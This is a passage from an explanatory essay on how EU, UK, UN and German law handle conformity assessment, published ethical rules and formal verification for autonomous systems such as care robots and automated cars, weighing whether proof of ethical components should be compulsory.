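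The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires a conformity assessment before a company sells a high-risk AI system. The assessment covers risk management, data, documentation, automatic records, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. This requirement was due to take effect in August 2026, but the Council approved a postponement on 29 June, as Pala (2026) reported in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*. The amendment came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The requirement will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

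Danish Standards explains in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* that one reason for the delay was to give companies access to the technical standards first. But Soares (2026) pointed out before the vote, in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, that systems already on the market by the new dates need not comply unless somebody significantly modifies them, though systems for public authorities have to comply by 2030. A care robot on sale in 2027 could therefore stay outside these rules for years, although ordinary product-safety law would still apply. Its developer might even hesitate to correct a bad ethical rule, in case the correction counted as a significant modification.

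For most stand-alone high-risk systems, the company assesses its own system. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, as do products that already require one under other EU laws. These may include a care robot sold as a medical device. The company has to document the system's logic, its main design choices and what it optimises for, and keep signed test reports. This file is for the authorities, while the public gets a register that briefly describes how most stand-alone systems operate.

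An ethical component with handwritten rules may not count as AI under the Act. The Act's introductory text excludes systems that only carry out rules defined entirely by people, but includes some that draw inferences from encoded knowledge. It isn't clear which group the Asimov robot's component belongs to. The care robot as a whole would almost certainly count as AI, because it learned to recognise falls from data.

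Cars have their own approval laws, and most of the AI Act doesn't apply to them directly. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024. It requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles and use it to judge whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. Companies commit an offence if they withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false safety information. The government called for evidence on the principles in June 2025 and planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

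The main UN rules in force are Regulation No. 157, which dates from January 2021 and covers cars that keep their lane and speed on motorways without the driver's help. The system must avoid reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions. An approval authority examines the manufacturer's safety documents and has the car tested, but the manufacturer can keep the detailed analysis on its own premises for inspectors to read. In January 2026, a UN working party approved draft rules for automated driving in general and sent them to its parent body for a vote in June. The draft would require manufacturers to present a safety case (an assurance case about safety).

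| | Formal proof | Independent checking | Publication of ethical rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | For some high-risk systems | No |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | No | Yes, by the government | The safety principles, but not a vehicle's own rules |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | No | Yes, by an approval authority | No |

### Germany's attempt to make the rules public

The German ethics commission that ruled out distinctions by age or sex in 2017 also called for public guidance on how to use and program automated vehicles, and for a suitable independent body to review that guidance (Rule 12 of its report). Charisi and colleagues had cited the German transport ministry's plans for such a policy as an example of a government giving designers ethical guidance.

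Germany's parliament put part of the commission's ethics into law. Since 28 July 2021, the Road Traffic Act has required driverless vehicles to give human life the highest priority when some harm is unavoidable. If lives are at risk whichever way the vehicle goes, it must not weigh people by their personal characteristics. The EU included the same ban in its 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles.

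Anyone can therefore read the most disputed rule, and no manufacturer may replace it with another. The Act does less to implement the rest of Rule 12. Manufacturers have to satisfy the Federal Motor Transport Authority, but the Act doesn't require them to publish how their software weighs a minor injury that is certain against a small risk of death. The Act also doesn't set up the independent review of programming guidance that the commission wanted.

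The ban on weighing people is unusually easy to state formally:

```
choice(situation) = choice(the same situation with people's
                           ages, sexes, etc. exchanged)
```

If the ethical component never receives anyone's age or sex, or any proxy for them, its choice can't depend on them, and proving this is trivial. The car may still treat people differently if its cameras recognise children later than adults. An authority that accepted the proof would also need to measure recognition separately for each group.

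### How much proof to demand

The law does not specify a method, so regulators must decide whether to require formal verification for machines that make ethical decisions. Fisher, Collins and colleagues (2018) argue in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* that greater autonomy requires much stronger checking, particularly by formal methods. Certifiers usually assume that a machine faces a limited set of hazards, that engineers can list them in advance, and that the list will not change. All three assumptions may fail for an autonomous machine in a changing environment.

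Testing alone also can't show that the most critical systems meet the standards people expect of them. In aviation, a catastrophic failure should typically occur less than once in a billion flight hours. To support that figure by testing, engineers would need about 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying nonstop would still need about 340 years.

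Luckcuck argues more generally that because robots can injure people, developers should use the most robust methods available to make the risk as low as is reasonably practicable. Luckcuck wants formal methods to complement testing, and cites a study in which a crude simulation reproduced all but one of 33 bugs from a robot's field test.

The main argument against making proof compulsory is that people will misread the certificate. Fisher, Collins and colleagues themselves stress that certification means only that a system is legally "safe enough" and its risk acceptable, not that it is guaranteed to be safe. A family choosing a care home is unlikely to read it that way, especially if the brochure mentions "verified ethics". In the worked example, the proof of the ethical component is flawless, yet up to 6.5% of falls may not lead to a call. The misplaced trust that worries Charisi and colleagues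 can arise even when the manufacturer supplies adequate disclaimers. After a disaster, society may overreact and restrict a technology that would have become useful with more time.

Requiring a proof could also distort the design. Farrell and colleagues note that badly chosen restrictions may make a system safe only because it is no longer meaningfully autonomous. A developer could also shrink the ethical component until the proof is easy, and move difficult judgements, such as what counts as a refusal, into software that the proof doesn't cover.

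Supporters of compulsory proof can reply that any certificate invites misreading. One based only on tests would mislead people just as much, with weaker evidence behind it. On this view, the remedy is to word the certificate more narrowly. For the care robot it might read:

> When version 1.4 of the decision software receives a report of a fall, it orders a call to the staff within 2 minutes, unless it has also received a report that the resident is responsive and refuses help. This certificate does not cover whether the robot detects falls or recognises refusals. In tests, the robot missed 6 of 300 staged falls.

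This is much better than "verified ethics", but critics can still object that if disclaimers don't prevent misplaced trust, a more careful one may not either, and that a carer working at night won't consult the certificate.

Fisher, Collins and colleagues offer a partial solution, a form of runtime monitoring in which the machine itself checks whether it is still within the limits of its certificate. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second drops to 10, the machine can treat it as faulty and alert someone. The care robot could turn on a red light whenever it can no longer watch the room reliably, so the staff would know without having to read anything. The solution is only partial because the robot wouldn't detect that the staff had stopped doing their rounds.

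The case for compulsory proof is strongest for components with explicit rules. Such a component can now be easy to verify, so a developer has little excuse for selling one that might break its rules. The case is much weaker for the whole robot or for its learned parts, where a regulator who insisted on proof would either ban the machine or encourage developers to prove whatever is easiest. Regulators could also address the misreading directly by forbidding companies to advertise a robot as "ethically verified" unless they state, in the same place, what the proof covers.
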